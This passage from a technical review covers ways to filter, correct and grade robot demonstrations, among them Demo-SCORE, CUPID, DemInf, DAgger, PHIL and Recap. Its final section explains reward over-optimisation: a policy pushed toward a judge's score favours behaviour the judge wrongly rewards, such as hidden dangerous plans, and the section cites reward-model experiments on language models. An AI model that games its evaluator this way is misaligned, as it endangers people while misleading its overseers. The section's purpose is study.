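| Better operators | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
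| Worse operators | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better and worse operators | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

On robomimic's Square task, adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' lowered the success rate of the policy without memory by 12 percentage points, but raised that of the policy with memory by 7. Later papers, including Sojib and colleagues' paper on Good in Bad, cite robomimic as evidence that removing the worst demonstrations helps, but on Square it helps only some learning methods.

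Good recordings still helped more than poor ones. With 200 recordings, the policy with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time when all of them came from the experienced operator and 73.3% when half came from the worse group. But both results used the same number of recordings, whereas a developer who deletes poor recordings has fewer to train on.

These figures are each policy's best result during training, found by repeated testing in simulation. Choosing the version that best predicted held-out recordings, or simply the last version, reduced the success rate by 10% to 100% relative to the best. How well a policy predicted people's actions was therefore a poor guide to whether it could do the task.

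### Why a successful demonstration can be hard to copy

Robomimic's less skilled operators differed from the others partly in speed. On Square, the worse group's recordings averaged 350 steps and the better group's 190, according to Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*. They argue that a dataset's quality depends on more than whether each recording ends in success. In their definition, a good dataset produces a policy that stays in situations like the recorded ones. They prove that

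D ≤ (1/H) Σ (H − t) dₜ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the situations the policy reaches and those the demonstrator reached. H is the number of steps, and dₜ is the average divergence between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's at step t, counting from 0. In a task of 100 steps, a disagreement at the first step counts 100 times as much as an equal disagreement at the last step, because it has more time to carry the robot off course.

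Inconsistent demonstrators make these disagreements larger, because a policy needs more data to learn a varied response than a uniform one. Pauses cause a similar problem. Suppose an operator hovers above the nut for nine recorded moments and lowers the gripper on the tenth, while the camera image barely changes. A policy without memory learns to lower the gripper with 10% probability at each moment. It will hover for a while if it samples its actions, but will never lower the gripper if it always takes the most probable one. A policy with memory can learn how long the pause usually lasts, which may be one reason such policies performed better with data from robomimic's slower operators.

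Variety in demonstrations can help or harm the trained policy, depending on its source. Belkhale and colleagues tested this in simulation with a scripted demonstrator. Random disturbances to the robot's movement improved the cloned policy up to a point, because the recordings then showed the right action from more positions. Random errors in the demonstrator's actions produced equally varied positions, but the recorded actions were wrong. These errors mostly averaged out over many recordings but did much more damage when there were few.

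Consistency is hard to measure in human recordings. Belkhale and colleagues measured how much operators' actions varied on the Square task. By their measure, the worse group's actions varied no more than the better group's, although the researchers could see operators gripping different parts of the nut. The measure compares single moments, so it can miss differences in strategy that develop over many steps.

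### Learning from the robot's own trials

A strategy that works for a person may fail when a robot copies it, and the simplest way to find out is to let the robot try. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* introduces Demo-SCORE, a filter based on this idea. The developer trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it, and records which trials succeed. The developer then trains a small classifier to predict from the arm's state at each moment whether the trial succeeded. Demo-SCORE applies this classifier to the human demonstrations and discards those with a low average predicted chance of success.

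The classifier can overfit to peculiarities of one version of the policy. Demo-SCORE therefore collects trials at several stages of training and checks each classifier against trials from the last stage. On a simulated peg task, the filter raised success from 79.9% to 94.4%, averaged over six mixtures of recordings. Without the check across stages, success reached 88.5%.

On four real tasks with 40 to 120 recordings each, filtering raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points. A longer task required a robot to fetch a cup, fill it with jellybeans and deliver it. A policy trained on 224 recordings, 100 of them by experts, never finished the task, but a policy trained on the filtered recordings finished it 20% of the time. In another task, the filter removed recordings in which people grasped a marker pen by the edge of its cap. All of these attempts had succeeded, and a human reviewer might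 not have seen anything wrong with them.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use trials to estimate how each recording affects the policy. Their method calculates from the model's gradients how much more or less likely the policy's actions in a trial would become if one recording counted slightly more in training. Leaving out a correction for the length of trials, the score of a recording k is

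score(k) = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ Iₖᵢ

Here m is the number of trials, Iₖᵢ is the recording's total influence on the actions in trial i, and Rᵢ is 1 if the trial succeeded and −1 if it failed. Suppose a recording has an influence of 2 on a successful trial and 5 on a failed one. Its score is (2 − 5)/2, or −1.5, so the recording is a candidate for removal.

In one real-world test, a robot had to tuck a box under a shelf. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the robot slid the box, and in the rest it picked the box up and moved it first. The researchers then changed the box's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy slid the box every time and always failed. After 25 trials, CUPID favoured the demonstrations in which the robot lifted the box, and the new policy succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Demo-SCORE could not work here because it had no successful trials to learn from.

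In a second test, the robot had to pull a book off a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background, and the policy learned to rely on the background. It succeeded 44% of the time. After CUPID removed many of the horizontal pulls with a white background, success rose to 84%. The demonstrators had made no mistakes in those recordings, which were harmful only because, combined with the rest of the data, they accidentally linked the white background to horizontal pulls.

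Agia and colleagues also compared CUPID's choices with robomimic's skill labels. Another filter, DemInf, kept recordings with higher skill labels, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. The benefit of deletion varied between tasks. For lifting a cube, about 15% of the recordings were enough, but for the Square task, removing almost any recording made the policy worse. On a demanding two-armed task, the researchers combined CUPID with a measure of consistency and trained a better policy with fewer than a third of the 300 recordings.

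A policy trained on poor data may break something during trials, and computing CUPID's scores takes about as much work as training the policy. Filtering can also reduce the range of situations the policy learns from, so the Demo-SCORE paper recommends using the method in the final stage of training and not in pretraining, where variety may be useful.

### Filtering without trials

DemInf avoids trials by looking for recordings in which actions are varied but predictable from the situation. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) measures this with mutual information:

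I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the action before seeing the situation, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. Suppose an operator uses a left grip and a right grip equally often. If the object's position always determines the grip, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the position predicts the grip 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits, and if the choice is random, it is zero. It is also zero if the operator always uses the same grip. DemInf estimates how much each recording contributes to the dataset's mutual information by comparing its moments with similar ones in other parts of the data.

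Sojib and colleagues' Good in Bad describes and builds on BED, a method that learns a weight for each recording while it trains a policy. A recording adds to the loss if the policy predicts its actions badly, or if its path or end point differs from the others'. Training lowers the loss by giving such recordings less weight. It could also lower the loss by giving every recording zero weight, so BED adds a penalty that keeps the total weight near the number of good recordings the developer expects.

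Both methods take hours or need a trained model. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a score that ranks a dataset in about ten seconds, compared with five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID. It breaks the gripper's path into slow and fast oscillations and adds up their power:

W = Σ |X(Ω)|²

X(Ω) is the strength of the oscillation at frequency Ω, and the sum covers all frequencies and the three spatial dimensions. The method removes the recordings with the highest scores, on the reasoning that novices' jerky corrections add fast oscillations.

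But the formula does not measure jerkiness. By Parseval's theorem, total power over all frequencies depends only on the size and number of the recorded positions, not their order. Shuffling the positions in a smooth recording would make it extremely jerky but leave its score unchanged. Longer recordings generally score higher, so the method may work largely by removing slow demonstrations.

The new filter nevertheless did well in experiments. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum used it to remove half the recordings in each of eight simulated tests, which drew on robomimic and a dataset from 15 non-experts. The average success rate rose from 58% to 74%, about the same as with DemInf (71%) or the datasets' own quality labels (72%). They also asked five older adults to show a real robot arm how to open a microwave. Each person supplied 15 to 20 recordings, and the researchers used each person's set to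 fine-tune a separate copy of π0.5, a large pretrained robot model. The copies succeeded 15% of the time on average when trained on all the recordings, and 38% when the new filter had removed 40% of them. DemInf reached 27%, though it did better than the new filter for one of the five people.

In the simulated tests, filtering with CUPID lowered average success from 58% to 53%, which conflicts with Agia and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that the comparison always removed half the recordings, and Agia and colleagues had found that the Square task needed nearly all of them. But DemInf and the new score removed just as many with better results, so the size of the cut cannot be the whole explanation. A filter that works in its developers' tests may need careful adjustment to work elsewhere.

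### Deleting the fumble and keeping the recovery

The best reason to keep flawed demonstrations is that they show how to recover from mistakes. Someone who knocks over a cup and sets it upright again has recorded what to do in a situation that careful demonstrators never reach. Deleting the whole recording removes that example, but training the robot to copy all of it also teaches it to knock over the cup.

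Good in Bad tries to keep the useful parts of flawed recordings. It first uses BED to identify recordings that agree with the majority. A script then divides every recording into steps, such as picking up an object and putting it in a drawer. For each step, the method models the range of normal behaviour in the recordings BED identified and measures how far each attempt falls outside that range. It removes a set number of the most unusual attempts and keeps the rest.

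Sojib and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close it. They used 40 good recordings and 20 flawed ones. Two of the researchers staged the flawed ones because recording novices' real mistakes could have been dangerous.

| Training data | Success on the full task |
|---|---|
| All 60 recordings | 15% |
| The 40 good recordings | 15% |
| Recordings kept by DemInf | 40% |
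| Recordings kept by BED | 45% |
| Segments kept by Good in Bad | 70% |

Deleting all the flawed recordings left success on the full task at 15%, though the arm picked up the broccoli more often. But each 15% figure represents only three successes in 20 trials. It is also unclear why BED did so much better than training on the 40 good recordings alone, since BED also deletes whole recordings. In four simulated tasks with novices' real mistakes, the differences were smaller. Average success was 65% with all the data, 71% after deleting the recordings known to be bad, and 73% with Good in Bad.

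Good in Bad does not look for recoveries and could delete some. In one coffee-making recording, the robot nudged a fallen coffee pod upright. The move was useful but rare in the data, so the measure of deviation rose sharply before falling as the robot returned to normal. The script that divides recordings into steps can also fail when someone repeats a step, as people do when recovering from a mistake.

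*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReTVL, a method that uses such retries to train a model to estimate how close the robot is to finishing, on a scale from 0 to 1. People mark when each correction begins, and the model learns to give that moment a lower value than the moments before the mistake and after the recovery. Around mistakes, this replaces the common method of labeling each moment by how much of the recording has passed, which would give the halfway point 0.5 even if the cup had just fallen over.

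The method then weights each short sequence of actions by how much the estimated value rises while it runs:

weight = (r − μ + 2σ)/4σ, limited to between 0 and 1

Here r is the rise in value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of such rises across the dataset. A sequence with an average rise gets a weight of 0.5. A fumble that lowers the value enough gets a weight of zero, while the correction that follows can get more than 0.5.

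Qin and colleagues had people annotate 30 recordings for each of four real tasks. They used the resulting model to weight 80 further recordings for the spoon task and 200 for each of the other three. They compared ReTVL with plain cloning and with weights from a progress model based on Recap, another robot-training method.

| Task | Plain cloning | Recap-style weights | ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
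| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but ReTVL did best on every task. This may be because it gave less weight to mistakes. On a set of mistakes that people had marked for testing, ReTVL gave an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for the Recap-style model. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a fall and then a rise does not fit every retry, because some corrections fail and people sometimes retry just to explore.

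### Asking for better data where it is missing

When every demonstrator did part of a task badly, deleting or down-weighting demonstrations doesn't help, so *LOPAL* (Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee, 2026) has the robot request new demonstrations of that part. The designer first defines a penalty, such as for a car leaving the track or a probe losing contact with a pipe. The program scores each moment by nearby penalties, then learns which positions go with high scores at each stage of the task. It can therefore use one recording for one bend in the track and another recording for the next.

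If no recording is good at some stage, the program draws a straight line between the nearest good stretches. As the robot approaches that stage, it slows down and turns on a red light, and the user can push the arm onto a better path. The robot's speed, as a share of normal, is

s = 0.4 + 0.6l

where l is the lowest score in the stretch just ahead, from 0 to 1. The arm moves at 70% of normal speed before a stretch with a score of 0.5, and at 40% before one with a score of zero. The corrected run becomes a new demonstration.

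In a driving simulation, all 15 recordings left the track somewhere. An older method that classes whole recordings as successes or failures did worse than the recordings themselves, because it had only failures to learn from and generated driving meant to be far from all of them. Scoring each moment separately produced far fewer penalties than averaging the recordings. On a real arm that had to trace a pipe, the new method performed up to 27.31% better than a version that ignored quality. Eight participants used less energy teaching the arm with LOPAL than guiding it through the whole task by hand. The approach needs a task whose faults a sensor or simple rule can detect, and Heidersberger and colleagues have not tested it on more complicated movements, such as those of two arms.

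### When unusual behaviour is correct

Filters that reward consistency can remove good behaviour because it is rare or varied. In the box test, lifting was the strategy that worked, but people lifted the box in more varied ways than they slid it. DemInf counted this variation as poor quality and did not favour lifting, so the policy kept sliding the box and failing. Adding a consistency measure to CUPID had the same effect, although it had improved CUPID's results on robomimic.

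Judging demonstrations by their consistency can distinguish a second correct strategy from a mistake. Sojib and colleagues collected 20 recordings of a robot picking up a pot by its left handle, 20 of it using the right handle, and 20 with errors. BED and DemInf both identified all the bad recordings without rejecting either correct strategy. But each correct strategy made up a third of the data, so the test does not show what would happen to one that only one or two people used.

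Trials can reveal that a rare strategy works, provided the policy is tested in the right conditions. Demonstrations of sliding the box were good until its weight changed, and CUPID found the value of lifting it only because the robot was tested after that change.

### Where the standard comes from

Every filter needs some standard of good behaviour. In some methods, people supply part of that standard directly. In others, an algorithm relies on something easier to measure.

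| Method | What counts as good | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Robomimic's groups | Recordings by experienced operators | A classification of the operators |
| Demo-SCORE | Recordings that resemble successful trials | A definition of success |
| CUPID | Recordings that make successful trials more likely | A definition of success |
| DemInf | Actions that are varied but predictable | The number of recordings to remove |
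| BED and Good in Bad | Agreement with the majority | The expected number of good recordings; for Good in Bad, also the number of segments to remove |
| The ten-second score | Low total power | The share of recordings to remove |
| ReTVL | Progress without a mistake that needs correcting | Success labels and the start of each correction |
| LOPAL | Few penalties at each stage | A penalty rule and corrections |

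The driving firm's rolling stops would get through most of these filters. If the firm defined success as a safe arrival, Demo-SCORE and CUPID would be unlikely to remove them. DemInf and BED could favour drivers who roll through every time, because those drivers are consistent. Rolling stops are also quicker than full stops, so a filter that removes slow recordings might remove the legal stops first. ReTVL would mark nothing, because a driver who rolls through a junction doesn't go back and try again.

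A penalty for crossing the line without stopping would reveal the habit even if all thousand drivers shared it. The firm could add the same rule to the definition of success in Demo-SCORE or CUPID, but that would help only if some drivers had stopped. With LOPAL, the car would slow down before the junction and request a demonstration of how to stop.

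## Correcting and grading robots after they have learned from demonstrations

Filtering can only choose among recordings people have already made. If the recorded drivers were careful and never touched the verge, the recordings contain no examples of steering back from it. Developers get such examples by letting the learned policy act and having a person either take over when it goes wrong or grade the attempt afterwards.

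### DAgger and human takeovers

*DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", is Ross and colleagues' remedy for compounding error. It alternates between running the policy and retraining it:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain and repeat.

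If the firm's car drifts onto the verge during a test, a driver labels each moment with the steering angle they would have chosen, which gives the next version of the policy examples of how to get back. The extra penalty for a trip is then at most roughly uTε, where T is the number of decisions, ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the demonstrator drives from then on. With 100 decisions, an error rate of 0.001 and u = 5, the bound is 0.5, compared with 10 for plain cloning.

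People find it hard to judge how far they would have turned a steering wheel when they can't feel the car respond. In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, a person watches the policy and takes control when it errs or seems about to. The actions they take while in control are called *corrections*, and the policy learns to copy them. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes another variant, ThriftyDAgger, which uses a risk budget to decide when the person should take over.

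DAgger corrects the learner's drift but still treats the person's actions as ground truth. Cloning a correction assumes it is a perfect target, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*. Drivers who roll through stop signs would still pass on the habit. Human gating adds another problem, because people correct only what bothers them. A driver who rolls through empty junctions will not intervene when the car does the same, and might press the accelerator when it stops.

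### When copying corrections backfires

Copying corrections can help a great deal. Li, Chen and colleagues had a robot arm push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. A policy cloned from 50 demonstrations succeeded in none of 40 trials from the hardest starting positions. After training on 40 more episodes with corrections, it succeeded in 23 of 40 trials.

In other experiments, adding corrections to the demonstrations made the robot worse. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), Fang, Huang and colleagues tested three two-armed tasks. On two of them, a policy trained on equal parts demonstrations and corrections did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone. The researchers think the mixture gave too much weight to situations in which the robot needed help.

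*ROVE* (2026) had operators take over a humanoid robot as it erased a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. Taking over a humanoid is difficult because the operator, who wears a motion-capture suit, has to match the robot's pose before moving it and cannot feel what it touches. On both tasks, even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hands back at first, and the policy that copied them was hesitant too.

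The timing of a takeover also affects what the robot learns. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected late and early corrections on four tasks with a real robot arm. For late corrections, operators watched the arm and took over when an error happened or looked likely. For early ones, they wore a headset that showed the gripper's planned path over the next 1.5 seconds, and took over before the arm carried out a bad plan.

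They then counted how often policies trained on the corrections made recovery moves when nothing had gone wrong. In 120 successful runs for each kind of correction, policies trained on late corrections made 214 needless recoveries, compared with 21 for those trained on early ones. A late correction often starts by undoing a mistake. If an operator takes over after the gripper has missed a banana, the recording begins with lifting the gripper and trying again, and the policy may learn to do this even after a good grasp.

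### Treating a takeover as a comparison

A takeover shows what the person did, but also that they rejected what the robot was about to do. Cloning ignores the rejection. Jiang and colleagues' method, PHIL, uses both. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps producing plans that the arm does not carry out. PHIL pairs each rejected plan A⁻ with the actions A⁺ that the arm performed over the same 1.5 seconds, and trains the policy to lower

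L = −log σ(β(ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)))

Here ℓ is the policy's cloning loss on a sequence of actions, β sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in ℓ, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the Bradley–Terry loss with −βℓ as the reward. The correction only has to be better than the plan it replaced.

The table gives success rates for the smallest sets of demonstrations, with five correction episodes and 25 test trials per figure.

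| Task | Cloning, late | Cloning, early | Comparison, late | Comparison, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 36% | 68% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 16% | 40% |
| Average | 37% | 40% | 31% | 54% |

Early corrections barely helped a policy that cloned them, though they made its movements cleaner. They helped much more when the policy learned from comparisons. Cloning did best with a mix of two early and three late episodes, averaging 52%, which suggests that some recoveries are worth copying. The same mix reduced the comparison method to 12%, for unclear reasons.

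PHIL builds on an idea tested in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025). When a person intervenes, the method predicts the next few situations the robot would have reached and assumes that the person would prefer the same correction in each. If the firm's car heads for the verge and the driver steers left, the method also learns that steering left is better than going straight on at the next several points along the predicted path. Looking further ahead covers more of the dangerous situations, but the same correction is less reliable in later ones. A turn that saves the car now could send it into oncoming traffic if made two seconds later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that includes both effects, so an intermediate distance is best.

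Comparisons don't always beat cloning. Li, Chen and colleagues found that adding a pairwise loss lowered average success from 88% to 69% in simulations where a program acted as the teacher. They suggest that ranking two sequences gives too little information about the other sequences the robot could produce. They also note that such losses need a policy that is already good, and PHIL did start from one trained on demonstrations.

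Their own method accepts any action a that satisfies

‖a − a⁺‖ ≤ r‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

where a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ is the robot's rejected one, and r is a number between 0 and 1. This resembles Sagheb and Losey's radius, except that the size depends on how much the person and the robot disagreed. If the robot would have turned the wheel 10 degrees, the person turned it 2 and r is 0.25, every angle from 0 to 4 degrees is acceptable. Training then favours the acceptable actions that the policy already finds likely.

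With accurate corrections, this method averaged 92%, slightly above cloning. With random noise added to the corrections, cloning fell to 71% and the new method only to 87%. On the hard block-pushing trials, the new method succeeded 35 times out of 40 and cloning 23. However, if every teacher makes the same mistake, the acceptable range is centred on that mistake.

### How Recap grades actions

Corrections require someone to notice a problem in time and fix it well. Recap, a method the robotics company Physical Intelligence released in November 2025, also learns from the robot's unassisted attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe it in *π\*0.6*, named after the model they trained, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

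The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of one task. The robot then attempts the task repeatedly. People judge each attempt on several measures of quality, which the developers combine into a single label, success or failure. This label determines the reward r at each step t:

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant
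- −1 at every other step

The total reward from any moment in a successful attempt is therefore the negative of the number of steps left. A second model, the *value function* V, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. It gives a low value to situations that usually lead to failure or a long delay.

The next step is to find out which actions helped. Physical Intelligence (2025), in a blog post also called *π\*0.6*, gives the example of a robot that can't insert a portafilter, the handled basket that holds ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The real mistake may have been gripping it at the wrong angle much earlier. To locate such mistakes, Recap computes each action's *advantage*, which is how much better things went over the next N steps than the value function had predicted:

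A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

In the subscripts, n stands for N, and o is what the robot observes. Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, because the robot has saved 30 steps. If the prediction is still 300 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −50. (Amin and colleagues scale the values to lie between −1 and 0, so that long and short tasks are comparable.)

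An action gets a positive mark if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and a negative mark otherwise. The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with the mark I as an extra input. For an instruction ℓ, the loss is

L(π) = −Σ [log π(a | o, ℓ) + α log π(a | I, o, ℓ)]

The first term is ordinary cloning, and the second, weighted by α, is cloning with the mark as an added input. In practice, the program omits the mark at random during training instead of computing both terms each time. When the robot is in use, the developers set the mark to positive, so the policy produces the kind of action that earned positive marks in training.

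Suppose a robot grips a portafilter badly 80% of the time and well 20% of the time. Bad grips earn a positive mark in 10% of cases and good grips in 60%. Of all positively marked grips, the good ones make up 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 60%. Asking for positive actions therefore triples the rate of good grips. Amin and colleagues can strengthen the effect with a setting β:

π̂(a) ∝ π(a) × (π(a | positive) / π(a))^β

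Setting β to 1 gives the 60% rate of good grips from the example, and setting it to 2 raises the rate to 90%. High values can make movements aggressive, so the researchers usually keep β at 1 and raise the threshold for a positive mark instead. No setting can produce a grip that the policy never uses.

Recap thus trains the policy on the bad actions that a filter would delete, but labels them as bad. Amin and colleagues compared it with advantage-weighted regression, which gives poor actions little weight, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. All three learned from the same shirt-folding data. Recap's policy had by far the highest throughput, meaning successful attempts per hour. The policy trained with advantage-weighted regression succeeded reasonably often but was slow.

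### What Recap achieved

The final model had more than twice the throughput of the same model after training on demonstrations but before practice on two of the hardest tasks, making a double espresso and folding varied laundry. Its failure rate was about half as high. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, where the researchers measured success on button-up shirts, one of the most difficult items. In a longer trial, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

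Amin and colleagues also tested whether Recap could remove one specific fault. When a T-shirt started in an awkward arrangement, the policy often folded it with the collar facing down. The researchers counted only folds with the collar up as successes. With this strict grading, and without any corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

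### Whether corrections deserve a positive mark

Recap gives a positive mark to every action a person takes while correcting the robot, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. But they also say that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, partly because taking over disrupts the task, and that corrections do little for subtle matters such as speed. Demonstrations of the final task also get only positive marks, although human actions in the earlier, broader training can get negative ones. Recap therefore treats human actions as evidence during the earlier training and as ground truth afterward.

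*ROVE* grades corrections too. It divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, while the operator is still adjusting, and a recovery stage, when the task progresses again. A penalty at the end of the adaptation stage lowers the value of everything before it. The value function also gives more weight to the better outcomes seen from each situation, so that clumsy attempts don't hide what was possible. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task.

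*ROVE* also did better on average than a version of Recap that marked everything after the adaptation stage as positive. That version trained its value function differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading corrections. A narrower test, with other settings equal, shows that the awkward first moments of a takeover matter. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, which treats those moments as part of the recovery, lowered success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%.

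*BEE* trusts corrections more in some directions of movement than in others. A model learns to predict how a person would correct each plan, and how much such corrections vary for each joint of the arm. Reinforcement learning then searches for actions that complete the task, subject to the limit

(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²/σᵢ² ≤ ε

Here D is the number of action dimensions, aᵢ is the policy's action in dimension i, âᵢ is the predicted correction, σᵢ is its standard deviation and ε is a fixed limit. A deviation of 2 units adds 4 to the sum if σᵢ is 1, but only 0.44 if σᵢ is 3. In a phone-charging task, the spread of people's corrections differed about threefold between joints.

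Across three real tasks and one simulated one, *BEE* succeeded 91% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the starting policy and 58% for an earlier method that used corrections without this distinction. On the task of hanging up a snack packet, the starting policy never succeeded, while *BEE* reached 85%. Using the raw corrections as direct targets gave clearly worse results on that task. However, operators can be consistently wrong. If they all share a bad habit, σᵢ is small and *BEE* keeps the policy close to that habit.

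### Giving credit when a person has helped

When a person takes over during an attempt, the attempt's final outcome can be the wrong label for some of its actions. Labeling every action in a successful attempt as a success rewards the policy for the mistake that made the person step in, while labeling every action in a failed attempt as a failure penalizes good corrections. Fang and colleagues' method, HABC, therefore applies the outcome label only to what the robot does after the last takeover. If there was no takeover, the label applies to the whole attempt.

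HABC also splits Recap's single value into two predictions. One is the probability p that the attempt will succeed, and the other, Vₑ, is minus the number of steps left if it does. The corresponding advantages are

Aᵥ = z(next) − z(now)

Aₑ = −1 + Vₑ(next) − Vₑ(now)

where z = log(p/(1 − p)). The method combines them into a weight for each action:

g = 1 + tanh((1 − p)Aᵥ + pAₑ)

The weight depends mostly on whether the action improved the odds of success when success is doubtful, and mostly on speed when success is likely. If p is 0.9 and the robot wastes a step without changing either prediction, Aₑ is −1 and the weight falls to 0.28. If p is 0.2 and an action raises z by 1 while Aₑ is 0, the weight is 1.66.

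Fang and colleagues tested HABC on closing a pencil pouch, filling a paper bag and packing a snack bag. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, first phase | Best HABC version after more practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Paper bag | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The middle column gives the fairer comparison, because every method that included practice on the robot had the same training budget in that phase. The last column reports the best version seen during further training, which tends to overstate performance. HABC also beat a method that kept only actions above an advantage threshold. That method used Recap's filter without the positive and negative marks that the policy sees, so the result does not show that HABC is better than Recap.

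### Separating corrections from outcome labels

The Recap experiments show what outcome labels can do alone, because two of the tasks used no corrections after the initial demonstrations.

| Task | Data in each of two rounds | Result after both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 unassisted attempts | Throughput up 50% |
| Fold a T-shirt with the collar up | 600 unassisted attempts | 97% success |
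| Assemble a box | 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with takeovers | Throughput doubled, after first falling |

The espresso and varied-laundry models learned from both human corrections and practice labelled by outcome. Amin and colleagues did not report a version trained on corrections without outcome labels, so it is unknown how much of the doubled throughput came from each. They say corrections fix large mistakes and show the robot things it would not have tried, while practice refines the details.

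HABC's results are consistent with this. Copying corrections alone lowered success on two of the three tasks, while HABC, using takeovers from the same kind of practice, raised it on all three. But HABC also learned from the robot's own successful attempts, so it had more data as well as better grading. The part of the method that rewards speed shortened successful attempts on every task, which Amin and colleagues would not expect corrections to do.

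*VLA-Precision* (2026) removed or replaced parts of a similar system one at a time. The full system averaged 96% success on four precise tasks. Without the action-copying term, which turns corrections into stable behaviour, success fell to 20%. It fell to 9% when the researchers replaced advantages with a search for the action with the highest predicted value. This second test changed how the system used outcomes rather than removing them, so the two figures don't measure the relative worth of corrections and labels. They do suggest that a system built around both can fail badly when it handles either one poorly.

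The firm's rolling stops show why it might need both. Recap's reward subtracts a point for each step, so a full stop scores worse than a rolling one unless someone marks the rolling stop as a failure. Suppose graders fail any trip that contains a rolling stop. A cloned car that stops fully at 15% of junctions would complete a route with ten junctions correctly about six times in a billion, so almost every trip would be labeled a failure and the car would learn nothing from the labels. If the firm graded each junction separately, the car could learn from the 15% that were successes. Or a safety driver could take over and stop the car, but only if the driver thinks it should stop.

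## What happens when the judge is wrong

Training on judgments means trusting judges instead of demonstrators, and judges are fallible too. The people who grade the firm's cars have their own blind spots and bad habits, and the firm trains the car to win their approval. The main objection to this approach is that it can make a judge's mistakes more harmful than a demonstrator's. A cloned policy repeats a mistake about as often as the demonstrators made it, but training a policy to raise a judge's score favours whatever the judge wrongly rewards, including behaviour that was very rare in the demonstrations.

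### How selection makes a rare fault common

Suppose a cloned car plans its route through a junction well 59% of the time and clumsily 40% of the time. In the remaining 1%, it plans to pass dangerously close to a cyclist outside the judge's camera view. To the judge, these dangerous plans look quicker and smoother than any others. The firm samples several plans, and the judge picks the one that looks best.

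| Plans drawn | Judge picks a good plan | Judge picks a clumsy plan | Judge picks a dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the clone) | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| 4 | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 85.1% | Almost 0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | Almost 0% | 63.4% |

Drawing four plans helps a lot, because at least one of them is usually good. By 16 plans, the judge almost never picks a clumsy one, and drawing more mainly gives dangerous plans more chances to appear. The judge's average score still rises from each row of the table to the next. This is *over-optimisation*, which means pushing a policy so hard toward a judge's score that the score rises while real quality falls.

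The earlier formula for two outputs, p(1 − p)(2q − 1), does not show this effect because it gives the judge a single accuracy, q. In this example, the judge is always right about clumsy plans and always wrong about dangerous ones, and harder selection makes those mistakes matter more.

### Measuring over-optimisation

The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

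Two formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

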